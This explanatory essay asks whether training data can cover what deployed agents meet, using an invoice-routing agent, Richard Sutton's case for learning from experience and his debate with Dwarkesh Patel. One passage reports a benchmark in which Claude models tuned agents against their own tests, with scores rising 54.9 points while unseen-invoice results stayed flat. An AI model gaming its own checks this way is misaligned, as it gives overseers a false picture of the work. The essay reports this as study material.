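# Can training data cover the situations an agent meets after deployment?

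## What do coverage, training data and experience mean?

Machine learning builds a system from examples. Engineers collect data, adjust a network's numerical weights until its outputs fit that data, and then run the network on new inputs. For a program that sorts photographs, the new inputs usually resemble the training examples. An agent, meaning a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action, has a harder task because its surroundings change, partly in response to its actions. Coverage is how heavily the training data represents the situations and actions that matter once the agent is in use.

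People disagree about how many of the situations an agent meets can be covered by training data. Companies that build agents train them before deployment on very large amounts of data. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training a system by letting it act and strengthening the behavior that earns reward), holds that an agent should learn from its own experience rather than from records of what people did.

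### The invoice agent

A company might use a language model to process its suppliers' invoices. A language model is a network that predicts text, and it becomes an agent when software lets it call tools, such as database queries, and feeds the results back to it. For each invoice, the agent checks that the supplier is approved, compares the invoice with the purchase order and delivery record, looks up the contract and budget, and sends the invoice to whoever has to approve it. Much of this depends on the company. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) catalogues business agents, including one for invoice matching that takes account of tolerances, earlier invoices, custom fields and logic specific to one customer.

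*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026), a paper on tracing agents' mistakes to their causes, gives an invented example. A clerk asks an agent to check a consulting firm's $45,000 invoice for data migration. The company's procedure, written in January, prescribes the standard checks for professional services under $50,000. In October the company lowered that threshold to $25,000 and required its Procurement office to review anything above it, but nobody updated the procedure. The agent makes five tool calls, all of which run without error, and advises standard approval. After the company pays the invoice, an internal audit flags it.

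The *state* is everything about the current situation that matters for what the agent should do, including, in this case, the October threshold. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent, here the invoice, the procedure and the query results. The agent's observations did not include the new threshold. The rule was in the company's knowledge base, but the agent was following the old procedure and searched there for contract terms. Its observations did include two hints: the supplier's record was flagged for Procurement review, and the purchase order listed Procurement's approval as pending.

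An *action* is whatever the agent does next, such as running a query or routing the invoice. The *policy* is the rule, here a trained network, that maps what the agent observes to an action. (Company rules go by other names below, to keep the word free.) *TRACE: Capability-Targeted Agentic Training* (2026), an unrelated paper with the same acronym, gives the policy of a language-model agent as

a_t ~ π_θ(· | h_t), with h_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_t).

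At step t, the model samples an action a_t from a distribution that depends on its weights θ and the history h_t of observations and actions so far. Each action is text that may include reasoning and tool calls. The model needs the history because a single observation rarely reveals the full state. For example, a decision may depend on both the amount on an invoice and a pending approval recorded in another table.

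A *reward* is a number that measures how well the agent did. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models build agents for businesses. It scores an invoice reviewer with a weight of 0.3 on whether each decision to flag is correct, 0.3 on the share of faulty invoices it catches, 0.2 on naming the fault and 0.2 on the reason it gives. At a real company, the score may come late or never. For the $45,000 invoice, the nearest thing to a reward is the audit finding, which doesn't identify the step that went wrong.

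*Deployment* is the period when the company has the trained system in use.

### How engineers make such an agent

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI, describes a current training method that begins with pretraining. The model processes 45 trillion tokens (words, fragments of words and pieces of images), and training adjusts its weights so that each next piece of text becomes more probable given what came before. During this stage, a model learns what invoices look like and how accountants write about them, but it will not learn what one company's October memo says unless somebody published it.

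In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, engineers assemble demonstrations that each pair a situation with the action an expert took in it, and train the model to produce that action. The expert is often another model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into the Olmo 3 models, counts about 4.9 million GPU hours used to generate synthetic data for the stages after pretraining.

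The next stage is reinforcement learning in environments, where the model attempts tasks and is rewarded automatically. DeepSeek-AI defines a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system. For office work, its engineers write mock tools that reproduce the interfaces and behaviour of real business software, and they turn failures that employees report into new tasks. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* describes training as alternating between a generator, which produces attempts, and a trainer, which uses the scores to compute changes to the weights. The Olmo team discarded tasks that the model nearly always passed, because it learns little from them.

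Laboratories vary the training procedure. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the preceding series, DeepSeek-AI trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then merged them by on-policy distillation. In this method, a single student model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for them. The later report, however, attributes essentially all of the gains from post-training to the scale, diversity and verifiability of the synthetic data and environments, with the optimisation procedure unchanged. If the developers' own account is right, much of the work of making an agent now consists of widening what its training covers.

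Outsiders can seldom check how much a model's training data covers. *Olmo 3* (2025) is an exception, since its developers released every stage, checkpoint and datapoint. Without such a release, outsiders mostly have to infer whether a given situation was in the training data.

After training, the weights of most current systems stay fixed. A company adapts the agent through its context, the text the model receives as input, which can be up to a million tokens long for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Adapting to information in the input without changing the weights is called in-context learning. Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy at this level, in which someone corrects the procedure file and the network stays the same. DeepSeek-AI mentions online learning, in which a model would keep learning during use, as a future paradigm.

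*Training data* is a fixed record that exists before deployment. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton explains *experience* as the agent's own stream of sensation, action and reward, which continues for as long as the agent operates. Reinforcement learning in environments falls between the two. The model gets some experience by acting and receiving rewards, but it does so in a mock company, and the stream ends before the model is deployed in a real one.

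### Instructive and evaluative feedback

Researchers call feedback instructive if it identifies the right action, and evaluative if it measures how well the learner's own action did. Instructive feedback is the same whatever the learner did, while evaluative feedback depends entirely on the learner's action and does not show whether another action would have done better.

Suppose the agent can send the $45,000 invoice to the accounts manager, to Procurement, to the legal department or back to the supplier. The label "Procurement" shows that Procurement is the right choice and the other three are wrong. A score of 0 for choosing the accounts manager rules out only that option. Even a score of 0.7 would not show that the choice was the best available, so a learner that gets only scores has to try other options. At a working company, a wrong try means a late payment or an audit finding.

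The difference shows in the mathematics of training. Given an instructed action a*, training lowers the loss −log π_θ(a* | h), which raises the probability of a* directly. Given only a score R for an action a that the agent chose itself, the simplest method moves the weights in the direction

(R − b) ∇_θ log π_θ(a | h),

where b is a baseline such as the average score. Actions that beat the baseline become more probable and actions that fall short of it become less so. An action that the agent never tries receives no score at all.

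Pretraining and fine-tuning give instructive feedback, because the record contains the next word or the expert's action. Reinforcement learning gives evaluative feedback. On-policy distillation gives instructive feedback in situations that the student reached by itself. One message can contain both kinds. When the clerk in the invoice case comes back to complain, the clerk reports an audit finding, which is evaluative feedback on the agent's advice, and adds that services above $25,000 now need Procurement's sign-off and competitive bids, which is instructive feedback.

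### Three strengths of coverage

People may mean quite different things when they call a situation "covered" by the data. Suppose the data consist of recorded situations s_1, …, s_n, each labeled with the right action, and s is a new situation.

- **Exact coverage**: s is itself one of the recorded situations.
- **Coverage by similarity**: some recorded situation lies close to s under a chosen measure of distance d, so that d(s, s_i) ≤ ε for some i and some small ε.
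- **Coverage by rule**: the data determine a rule that also holds in s. Put more carefully, all the rules that the learner can represent and that fit the data prescribe the same action in s, and that action is right.

Suppose the company's records since October contain four consulting invoices. Those for $12,000 and $24,000 went through standard approval, and those for $26,000 and $60,000 went to Procurement. A $45,000 invoice then arrives from a firm the company has never dealt with. It lacks exact coverage because no recorded invoice matches it. The closest recorded amount is $15,000 away, and whether that counts as similar depends on the measure. But if the learner assumes that the company applies a single threshold to the amount, the new invoice has coverage by rule, because the threshold must lie between $24,000 and $26,000 and any threshold in that range sends $45,000 to Procurement.

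By contrast, an invoice for $25,300 is only $700 from a recorded case, but the records don't determine whether it goes to Procurement. It would under a threshold of $25,000 but not under one of $25,500. Adding the text of the October rule to the data would settle this for every amount. One written sentence can cover more invoices than any number of logged decisions, which is a large part of the case for training on text.

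Coverage by rule depends heavily on what the learner assumes. The four records are consistent with a rule that depends on the supplier as well as the amount. The learner also can't tell from them how to handle a $45,000 order of laptops, and in the case Zhao and colleagues describe, the new threshold applies only to professional services.

Exact coverage can also give an agent the wrong answer. Suppose the same firm sends the same $45,000 bill in August and again in November. Every field the agent sees may match except the date, but the state has changed, so the answer in the August record is now wrong. Matching observations guarantee matching states only if the observations include everything that matters.

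Srivastava and colleagues deliberately left a gap in coverage. In their invoice task, a language model builds an agent to flag suspicious bills, and the agent is then tested on 60 invoices that the model has not seen. The material available during construction contains no examples of several types of fault and omits the decision rule, which the model has to get by asking a simulated business user. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 97% in one set-up, on a strict measure that takes the lowest score for each invoice across three independently built agents. It could hardly have done so from the examples alone. It reached 26% when a step was added in which it wrote its own tests and tuned the agent against them. Three builds per condition are too few to explain the difference, but tests that a model writes from incomplete material can easily miss what the material lacks. In the one revision of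 an invoice agent that Srivastava and colleagues tracked for the older Claude Opus 4.8, the score on the model's own tests rose by 54.9 points while the score on the unseen invoices did not change.

### Distribution shift and generalisation

Coverage depends on how often each situation appears in the training data, as well as whether it appears at all. If a situation s occurs with frequency p(s) and the agent errs in it at rate e(s), the agent's overall error rate is the sum of p(s) × e(s) over all situations. *Distribution shift* is a difference between p in training and p in deployment, and it can change the agent's error rate even if the agent stays the same.

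Suppose the agent errs on 40% of invoices between $25,000 and $50,000 and on 1% of the rest. If invoices in that range make up 2% of the training records, the agent's overall error rate on those records is about 1.8%. If the company then hires more consultants and the range grows to 20% of its invoices, the overall rate rises to 8.8%. Any general success rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks used to calculate it. DeepSeek-AI says DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can complete over 95% of real-world tasks, but a company whose work consists mostly of the remaining tasks would see a much lower figure.

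The October change is also a distribution shift, though a drastic one. The threshold in force is part of the state, so no state with a $25,000 threshold appears in records from before October.

Shifts of this kind are to be expected because of how real-world records are produced. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024), a Cambridge thesis on agents that must handle new tasks without practice, points out that these records come from whichever person or controller was running the system, who was trying to do the job well rather than produce varied data. The records therefore end up small and homogeneous. If clerks sent every $45,000 invoice to the accounts manager, for example, the records don't show what happens when such an invoice is handled differently. Researchers measure this gap in actions with a coverage ratio, which compares how often a policy would take an action with how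 often the records contain it.

*Generalisation* is the effect of training in some situations on behaviour in others, for better or worse. It is a property of the trained system, whereas coverage is a property of the data, so training may fail to find a rule even when the data determines it. If the data leaves the answer open, the network will still produce one, because a policy always outputs some action. The agent in the $45,000 case had a habit of following the written procedure, which is usually good, but here it led the agent to continue despite two warnings in its own query results. Training on other companies' invoices might have given it the habit of stopping at a pending approval, and it could then have caught the mistake without ever seeing the October rule.

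## What does Richard Sutton say experience gives that data cannot?

The clerk's complaint about the $45,000 invoice would not change most current agents' weights. Richard Sutton considers this the main flaw in language models. He thinks an agent should learn from whatever happens to it for as long as it operates, and that no record made in advance can replace that learning.

Sutton invented temporal-difference learning, a core method of reinforcement learning, and shared the 2024 Turing Award for computing. He set out his case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), an essay with his former student David Silver, who is known for the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He made the case again in an interview with Patel in September 2025, and returned to it in a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, with Javed, another former student. His position,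 or at least his wording, softened between the Patel interview and the podcast.

### The argument as premises

Written out step by step, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Normal life contains no training data. An agent sees what it did and what happened next, but nobody hands it the action it should have taken.
2. Without a goal, no action is right or wrong. A system that only predicts text has no goal in the world, so it has no standard for the right thing to say.
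3. An agent can check knowledge about its own stream of experience against that stream. If it predicts what an action will lead to, it can act and see.
4. Human data runs out. People have recorded only so much, and their records leave out whatever nobody has discovered yet.

Therefore an agent should learn mainly from experience, and should go on learning for as long as it is in use.

The claim about normal life concerns what an agent has available to learn from after deployment. If it holds, a system that can learn only from labeled actions has to stop learning when people stop labeling. It doesn't follow that labeled actions are a bad way to start, although in 2025 Sutton often talked as if it did, and much of his disagreement with Patel is over this inference. Sutton proposes goals and predictions in place of labels. A goal yields rewards, and predictions yield a second, much larger source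 of correction. His point about human data is separate, since it would limit imitation even if labeled actions were available every day. Sutton and Javed's conclusion that learning should never stop also relies on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it.

### An agent with four parts

Sutton described to Patel an agent with four parts. The policy picks actions. The perception component uses what the agent has observed to work out the present state. In the invoice case, it would have to retain the pending approval from one query while the agent ran the next. The value function estimates numerically how well things are going. The transition model predicts what follows from each action, for instance that standard approval of a large consulting bill leads to trouble with the auditors.

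The value function is there because rewards come late. The founder of a company may wait ten years for a payoff, and a chess player has to wait for the end of the game. Temporal-difference learning gets around the wait by comparing each prediction with the next one. Let V(s) be the total future reward that the agent expects from state s. When it moves from s_t to s_{t+1} and receives a reward r_{t+1}, its prediction error is

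δ_t = r_{t+1} + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose a chess program puts its chance of winning at 0.50, captures a rook, and now puts the chance at 0.70. The game isn't over and no reward has arrived, but with γ = 1 the error is already +0.20, and the program can strengthen the move at once. In the training rule for evaluative feedback, δ_t takes the place of (R − b). The same error also corrects V itself.

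For the invoice agent, this would mean that seeing a pending approval lowered the value it assigned to carrying on, long before any auditor arrived. This would work only if the agent had already been through enough audits to associate pending approvals with them.

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel points out that a language model rewarded only for the outcome learns on the order of one bit per episode, though the episode may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Sutton agrees that the reward is small, but replies that the agent learns its transition model, which predicts what happens next, from everything it senses, including the reward. Each query result, and each answer from a colleague, tests a prediction. On this account, much of what experience offers is *instructive* feedback on predictions, because it shows the agent exactly what happened. The feedback on its actions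 is mostly evaluative.

Sutton does not think any of this makes an agent generalize well. He told Patel that performance depends on applying what the agent learned in one state to another, and that the field has very few automatic methods for making this happen. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, finds a solution to the problems it is given, but if several solutions fit, nothing in the procedure favors the one that generalizes. Experience helps by providing data from the part of the world the agent is in, but the agent must still generalize from the last invoice to the next.

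### Streams, grounding and rewards

Silver and Sutton wrote their essay as a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*. They expect future agents to differ from the language models of early 2025 in four ways.

The agents would operate in *streams* of experience instead of short conversations. A health assistant connected to a person's wearable devices could follow their sleep and diet for months and adjust its advice based on the results. It could also recommend a step that doesn't help at first, or even sets the person back, but benefits them later. A system that aims only at the outcome of the current conversation would not take that later benefit into account.

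Agents would interact with their environment directly through *actions and observations*, and not only through dialogue with a person. They might run code and read the output, operate a computer through its ordinary screen, or point a telescope. This part of the forecast has largely come true, since agents that query a company's databases already work this way.

The agents' *rewards* would measure what their actions caused. Silver and Sutton contrast these "grounded" rewards with human prejudgement, where an expert rates the agent's proposal before anything has happened. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was good is supplying one, while an expert who approves the recipe after reading it is prejudging. In the invoice case, the audit finding is grounded, and a reviewer who scores the agent's advice on the day is prejudging. The difference matters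 because an agent trained on prejudgement can't find a strategy that the judge underrates.

People would still choose the goals. Silver and Sutton suggest a network that takes the agent's interactions with its user and environment as input and outputs a single number as the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent learns to increase this reward, while the user's reported satisfaction adjusts the network, changing which measurements count toward the reward. They present this partly as a safety measure, because people could correct a badly chosen reward before it did great damage, though they add that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. They also concede that an agent acting alone for long periods gives people fewer chances to step in.

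Finally, the agents would *plan and reason* with a model of their actions' consequences, whereas the language models of the time imitated human chains of thought. An agent trained on the thoughts of people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on those of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People needed experiments to get past each stage. Silver and Sutton argue that without some such contact with the world, an agent can only repeat what people already believe.

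Silver and Sutton write in a footnote to the essay that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and human interaction is part of it. This qualifies the claim that normal life contains no training data. The clerk's complaint was partly instructive feedback, and it arrived in the agent's own stream. When Patel raised school as a counterexample, Sutton took back the word "never" and called formal schooling an exception. The claim is therefore about how often the world supplies right answers, and that frequency may well be different for an office agent surrounded by people who correct it than for an infant or a squirrel.

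### Is imitation a kind of reinforcement learning?

In the interview, Patel first objected that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton answered that the tokens arrive whatever the model predicts, so predicting them well changes nothing in the world, and he would not call that a goal.

In the written reply, Patel went further and described imitation as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon. Each episode lasts one token, and the model earns a reward according to how well it predicted the true one. It is possible to make this exact. Suppose the record continues with the token a*, and the model gets a reward of 1 if it produces a* and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is then simply the probability it gives to a*, and reinforcement learning moves the weights along

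∇_θ π_θ(a* | h) = π_θ(a* | h) ∇_θ log π_θ(a* | h).

Imitation learning moves the parameters along ∇_θ log π_θ(a* | h). The reward moves them in the same direction, but the update is scaled down by the factor π_θ(a* | h). So Patel is right that the methods are continuous, but the difference in size matters in practice. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.001, the push toward that token is a thousand times weaker under the reward, because the model has to sample the token before it can be rewarded for it. Imitation is therefore the faster way to learn something the model would hardly ever try.

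But the equation also shows the basis of Sutton's complaint. After each guess, the next history comes from the record, whatever the model guessed, so nothing in the training depends on where the model's own token would have led. Sutton means consequences when he talks about experience, and an episode one token long has none, so the identity holds but does little to answer him.

Patel had a better reply when he pointed to the models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their developers rewarded them for correct answers, so the models seem to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton accepted this for mathematics, where a system can have the goal of finding a proof. The premise that models lack goals is then true of those that have only been pretrained, but false of agents that have also gone through reinforcement learning, as nearly all the agents companies now use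 have. The remaining objection is about where the rewards come from and when they stop. Patel, summarizing the other side's case, calls the training environments "human furnished playgrounds".

### The bitter lesson and the use of a head start

Silver and Sutton give two reasons for thinking that human data runs out. The first is that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the high-quality text that can still improve a strong model. They say that progress from imitation alone is demonstrably slowing, but they offer no measurements. The effort that DeepSeek-AI now puts into synthetic tasks and environments at least fits the claim that human text is no longer enough. The second reason is that new theorems and technologies lie outside what people have written down, however much they have written.

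In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who build their own knowledge of a subject into their systems see improvement sooner but later fall behind. Many people in the industry took the essay as a justification for building ever larger language models.

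Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They are a positive example because they absorb enormous amounts of computation and get much better as a result. They are a negative one because they learn from human knowledge in the form of text, so their builders depend on a supply they cannot increase at will. He had earlier told Patel that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the lesson. When Patel asked whether the lesson would still hold after human-level AI arrives, Sutton said that it was an empirical observation about one period of history and need not apply to the next seventy years.

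Patel's main reply is that even if experience wins eventually, human data may be the way to get there. In the interview, Sutton refused to call what a language model knows a "prior", meaning a first guess for later learning to improve, arguing that a prior has to be about some truth and text prediction defines none. Patel thinks the label doesn't matter as long as a model of what people say helps the system start learning from things it can get right or wrong. He thinks it obviously does, since nobody could have trained a model to win an Olympiad by reward alone.

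For example, suppose a task accepts only one answer, 20 tokens long, and the model chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000. An untrained network that guesses at random finds the answer once in 10^100 attempts, so in practice it never receives a reward and never learns. A pretrained network that gives each correct token a probability of 0.8 finds it about once in 87 attempts, which is often enough to learn from.

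AlphaZero is the natural counterexample. It learned Go without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo, which had started from them. Sutton cites this as a case of human knowledge getting in the way. Patel thinks it shows only that human games stop helping at sufficient scale, since AlphaGo was superhuman too. A program may be able to learn Go without human games because every game has a winner, so two untrained copies get a usable signal from each game, however badly they play. A network that produces random text about a supplier's invoice gets no such signal, because it will not get anything right by accident.

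Silver and Sutton's leading example supports Patel on this point, because the system learned from human data first. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, trained on about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker. As the essay predicts, experience outweighed the human data, by about a thousand to one.

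Sutton told Patel that one can in principle start with human knowledge and add the scalable method afterwards, but that in practice this has always turned out badly because people get attached to the first approach. He said he was speculating about the psychology. This may be a fair criticism of researchers, but it gives no reason to think that training on a large amount of text harms the network itself.

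### How far the two sides had converged by 2026

In the Sequoia Capital podcast, an interviewer asked whether the problem was too much training before release. Javed said no. He was fine with any amount of pretraining, and with post-training, but had one big disagreement, which was that the model stops learning when people start to use it. Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that he seems to oppose prior knowledge only because everyone else neglects learning. He put language models at 20 to 25% of intelligence and called them an amazing scientific breakthrough.

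Patel had already moved toward Sutton's view in his written reply. He agreed that language models lack continual learning, need far too much data for what they learn, and depend on a supply of human data that will run out. He also predicted that if language models reach human-level AI first, the systems they build next will follow Sutton's design.

Both sides now accept a head start from human data and want learning to continue after deployment. They disagree about whether engineers can add continual learning to existing networks. Patel suggests letting a model call fine-tuning as a tool, so that it could decide what to teach itself, but claims no expertise on whether that would work. Javed accepts pretraining but thinks the existing networks are the wrong starting point. The algorithms Javed and Sutton favor, including continual backpropagation, have to learn how to learn while they acquire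 their first knowledge, so somebody would have to train a new foundation model from scratch.

What counts as learning is also somewhat unclear. A footnote in the essay by Silver and Sutton says that an agent may adapt to its experience by any means, including in context. By that standard, an agent that reads the clerk's correction and sends the next large invoice to Procurement has learned from experience. But when the Sequoia interviewer brought up in-context learning and stored memories, Sutton objected that the weights never change. He wants the process that formed the network's concepts to continue, and text in a context window does not continue it. This standard is much stricter, and current agents fail it almost by definition.

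Javed named a partial exception in the coding company Cursor, which updates the weights of its autocomplete model using large batches of user behavior. He counts this as continual learning but finds it inefficient, because what the model learns from one user has to compete with what it learns from a hundred thousand others. A company whose approval threshold changed in October would want only its own agent to learn about the change.

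In July 2026, Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's AI firm, and founded Oak Lab in Toronto to pursue the stricter standard. According to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture is a bet against today's AI models*, Sutton wanted to take "a slightly different path" that rethinks deep learning entirely. Oak Lab is working on algorithms that learn in real time and neither store nor replay data. Such an agent would have no training set, because it would discard each observation after using it to update its weights. The long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts. Javed admits that this is impossible with current memory technology, but hopes that cheaper computation and better algorithms will make it possible in five to ten years. Oak Lab has not yet shown that its approach can match current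 language models, and Javed expects results to get worse before they get better.

### Discovery and the proofs of autumn 2026

Sutton applied the argument to science in a June 2026 speech, covered in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He argued that discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the ones that work. A generative model can produce variations but cannot tell which are good, so it loses any good ones it finds. Sutton quoted an old joke about a paper whose good parts were not novel and whose novel parts were not good.

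Five months later, AI had solved some of the best-known problems in mathematics. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The same month, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* describes the reactions of the researchers most closely associated with the hypothesis. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every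 step of an argument. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

These results do not refute Sutton, because his speech was about *ordinary* generative AI, meaning models that do not evaluate their output as they run. He said that systems with some means of evaluation were already capable of true discovery, and his examples included AlphaProof and Claude Code, a programming agent built on a language model. The results would refute the broader claim that systems built on language models cannot discover anything. Some coverage gives the impression that he said this, including the article in The Indian Express, which leaves out his qualification.

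The autumn proofs mostly fit this narrower claim. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* explains that a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, but only arguments that pass Lean's check survive. This process follows Sutton's order of variation, evaluation and retention. In the Riemann case, a person also did some of the selecting: Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem, and Claude then supplied key steps. Human steering was not always necessary, though. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that an internal Claude model discovered the proof of Valiant's conjecture, a 47-year-old problem about whether certain algebraic calculations have a shortcut.

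An earlier result shows the loop in more detail and casts doubt on the idea that evaluation has to come from outside the model. A staff member at Anthropic who was not a mathematician asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When told to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros of the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. This work led to a new bound but did not settle the hypothesis. The numerical checks are the kind of outside test Sutton has in mind. But the copies also refereed one another's work, looked for counterexamples and proved the finding again from scratch, and in those steps a language model was judging a language model's output.

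Sutton could consistently say that a model arranged in this way is no longer pure generative AI. But the claim would then rule out little, because any system that made a discovery would turn out to have had an evaluation step somewhere. The claim is more useful as a prediction that discoveries will come early and in great numbers where results are easy to check, and slowly elsewhere. So far that prediction looks right.

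The proofs also show that, although human data cannot contain what nobody has discovered, this limits a system trained on the data much less than it might seem. In October, OpenAI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that the proof uses many things people had toyed with but never had the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. With a reliable check on each attempt, a model can combine known ideas in new ways and get well past its training data while still using much of it.

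### Mathematics and the empirical world

Sutton had set mathematics apart from empirical subjects before any of these proofs appeared. When Patel brought up the Olympiad medal in 2025, Sutton replied that mathematics is more like ordinary planning, which works out the consequences of assumptions, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned." He repeated the point to Sequoia Capital in 2026. A program playing a game has the rules for how the pieces move, and a program working on a proof has the rules for which operations are available and what each one does.

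To plan, an agent needs to know the next state for each action it might take, s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t). Lean computes T exactly, quickly and as often as needed. Nobody can compute how a Procurement office will handle a consulting invoice, and in the example the office's handling changed in October, so the agent has to estimate T from what it has seen and keep correcting the estimate.

An agent can gain experience much faster in mathematics than in the real world. AlphaProof could generate a hundred million proofs because each one required only computation. Silver and Sutton point out that nobody can complete the trials for a new drug overnight, and they expect such delays to slow AI's improvement of itself. The delays also slow their own program, since an agent that has to learn from real consequences has to wait for them.

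Sutton told the Sequoia interviewers that the field has no system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it, although he allowed that somebody might find an odd counterexample. MuZero, a DeepMind program cited in his essay with Silver, is a fairly prominent one. It mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a model it had learned. Javed immediately corrected Sutton's claim, saying that no system does this with abstractions it discovered for itself. Predicting the next screen of a video game falls far short of forming the concept of an approval threshold because predictions about invoices keep failing.

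Evidence from the empirical sciences is thinner. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge research ideas that language models had derived from their papers. Thousands took part, and the study's conclusion is its title, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. Sutton would expect this of models that generate ideas without testing them. But the study supports him only weakly, because the scientists judged the ideas before anyone had run the experiments, which is the kind of prejudging he and Silver object to. An idea that seems unimaginative might still work. Understanding AI leaves open whether the ability behind the Riemann proof extends much beyond mathematics and code, and raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics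 but struggle to plan a wedding.

The strongest premise is that an agent can check its knowledge against its own stream of experience. The others hold only within limits. Right answers are scarce in normal life but not absent, only pretraining lacks a goal, and the shortage of human data constrains only systems that do nothing but imitate. Together, the premises make a good case for learning after deployment but a poor one against training on records first. How much an agent gains from checking depends on how soon the check comes. A proof checker returns a result within moments. The audit of the $45,000 invoice came after the company had paid, and by then the agent could have sent any number of other invoices the same way.

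## Do records say what to do in ordinary situations?

Sutton's case for learning from experience starts with the claim that normal life never shows an agent which action it should take. If he is right, a company can't prepare an agent to route invoices by recording ordinary office work, because the recordings wouldn't show which action the agent should take. But clerks route invoices every day, and the company's software stores what they did with each one, which looks a lot like a record of ordinary situations with the right action attached.

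Sutton made an exception for school, but he told Patel that his claim might hold even there, and he explained why in the Sequoia Capital podcast. A pupil who hears that the capital of France is Paris has the right answer, but still has to find the muscle movements that produce the word, because nobody has told the pupil how to pronounce it. An animal's output consists of muscle movements, and nobody gives it examples of those. Sutton concludes that no animal learns by supervised learning, that is, by training on situations labeled with the correct output.

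The claim therefore depends heavily on what counts as the action. Schools supply any number of right answers, and no muscle commands at all.

### Four kinds of record

Engineers can train an agent on text, demonstrations, logs that include outcomes, or written rules, and each determines something different.

Training on text teaches a model to predict what somebody wrote, whether or not it describes the right action. Suppose the training data contain a forum post in which an accountant recalls sending a $45,000 consulting invoice to the accounts manager. Training makes those words more probable, even if the accountant writes in the next line that the auditors were furious. A model that also learns to predict the next line may learn that the choice was a mistake. So the right action is often in the text, but mixed in with wrong ones, jokes and fiction. Sutton told Patel that language models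 learn from situations paired with what a person did. Most text records less than that, since people usually write about their work afterwards and leave out whatever seemed too dull to mention.

A demonstration records an action that one person took. When a clerk opens the $45,000 invoice and selects Procurement, the software can store the screen and the choice together. If the choice was right, it was right for someone with the clerk's permissions and knowledge that morning.

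A log with outcomes adds a result, but only for the action somebody took. In the original case, the log would contain standard approval followed by an audit finding. It would not show whether Procurement would have cleared the invoice in a day or held it for six weeks. Sutton does not object to this kind of record, because it shows consequences.

A written rule covers cases that nobody has met yet, but somebody has to interpret it before it determines an action. The October rule sends professional services above $25,000 to Procurement. If an invoice comes to $24,000 plus $2,400 in tax, the agent needs to know whether tax counts. If a firm bills one job as two invoices of $20,000, the agent needs to know whether the limit applies to the invoice or to the job. A supplier that installs software and then trains the staff for a week may be selling a product, a professional service or both. A clerk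 would settle these questions by asking a colleague or by knowing what the rule was for. Until the company settles them, the rule doesn't determine what to do with borderline invoices, where an agent most needs help.

### The "Paris" argument

Javed extended Sutton's example in the Sequoia Capital podcast. He said that if he moved his mouth, tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to pronounce "Paris", a very different sound would come out. So even a perfect recording of Sutton's muscle movements would give Javed the wrong action.

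To put this in symbols, let f_T(u) be the sound that the teacher's vocal tract makes from muscle commands u, and f_L(u) the sound that the learner's makes. The teacher uses commands u_T, and the learner hears y = f_T(u_T). The learner now needs commands u_L such that

f_L(u_L) = y.

Hearing the word gives the learner the target sound y, but not the muscle commands u_L needed to produce it. Copying the teacher's commands would produce f_L(u_T), which is a different sound, so the learner has to try something, listen, and adjust. The teacher's word is instructive feedback about the sound, but for the muscle commands it is only a standard for judging each attempt.

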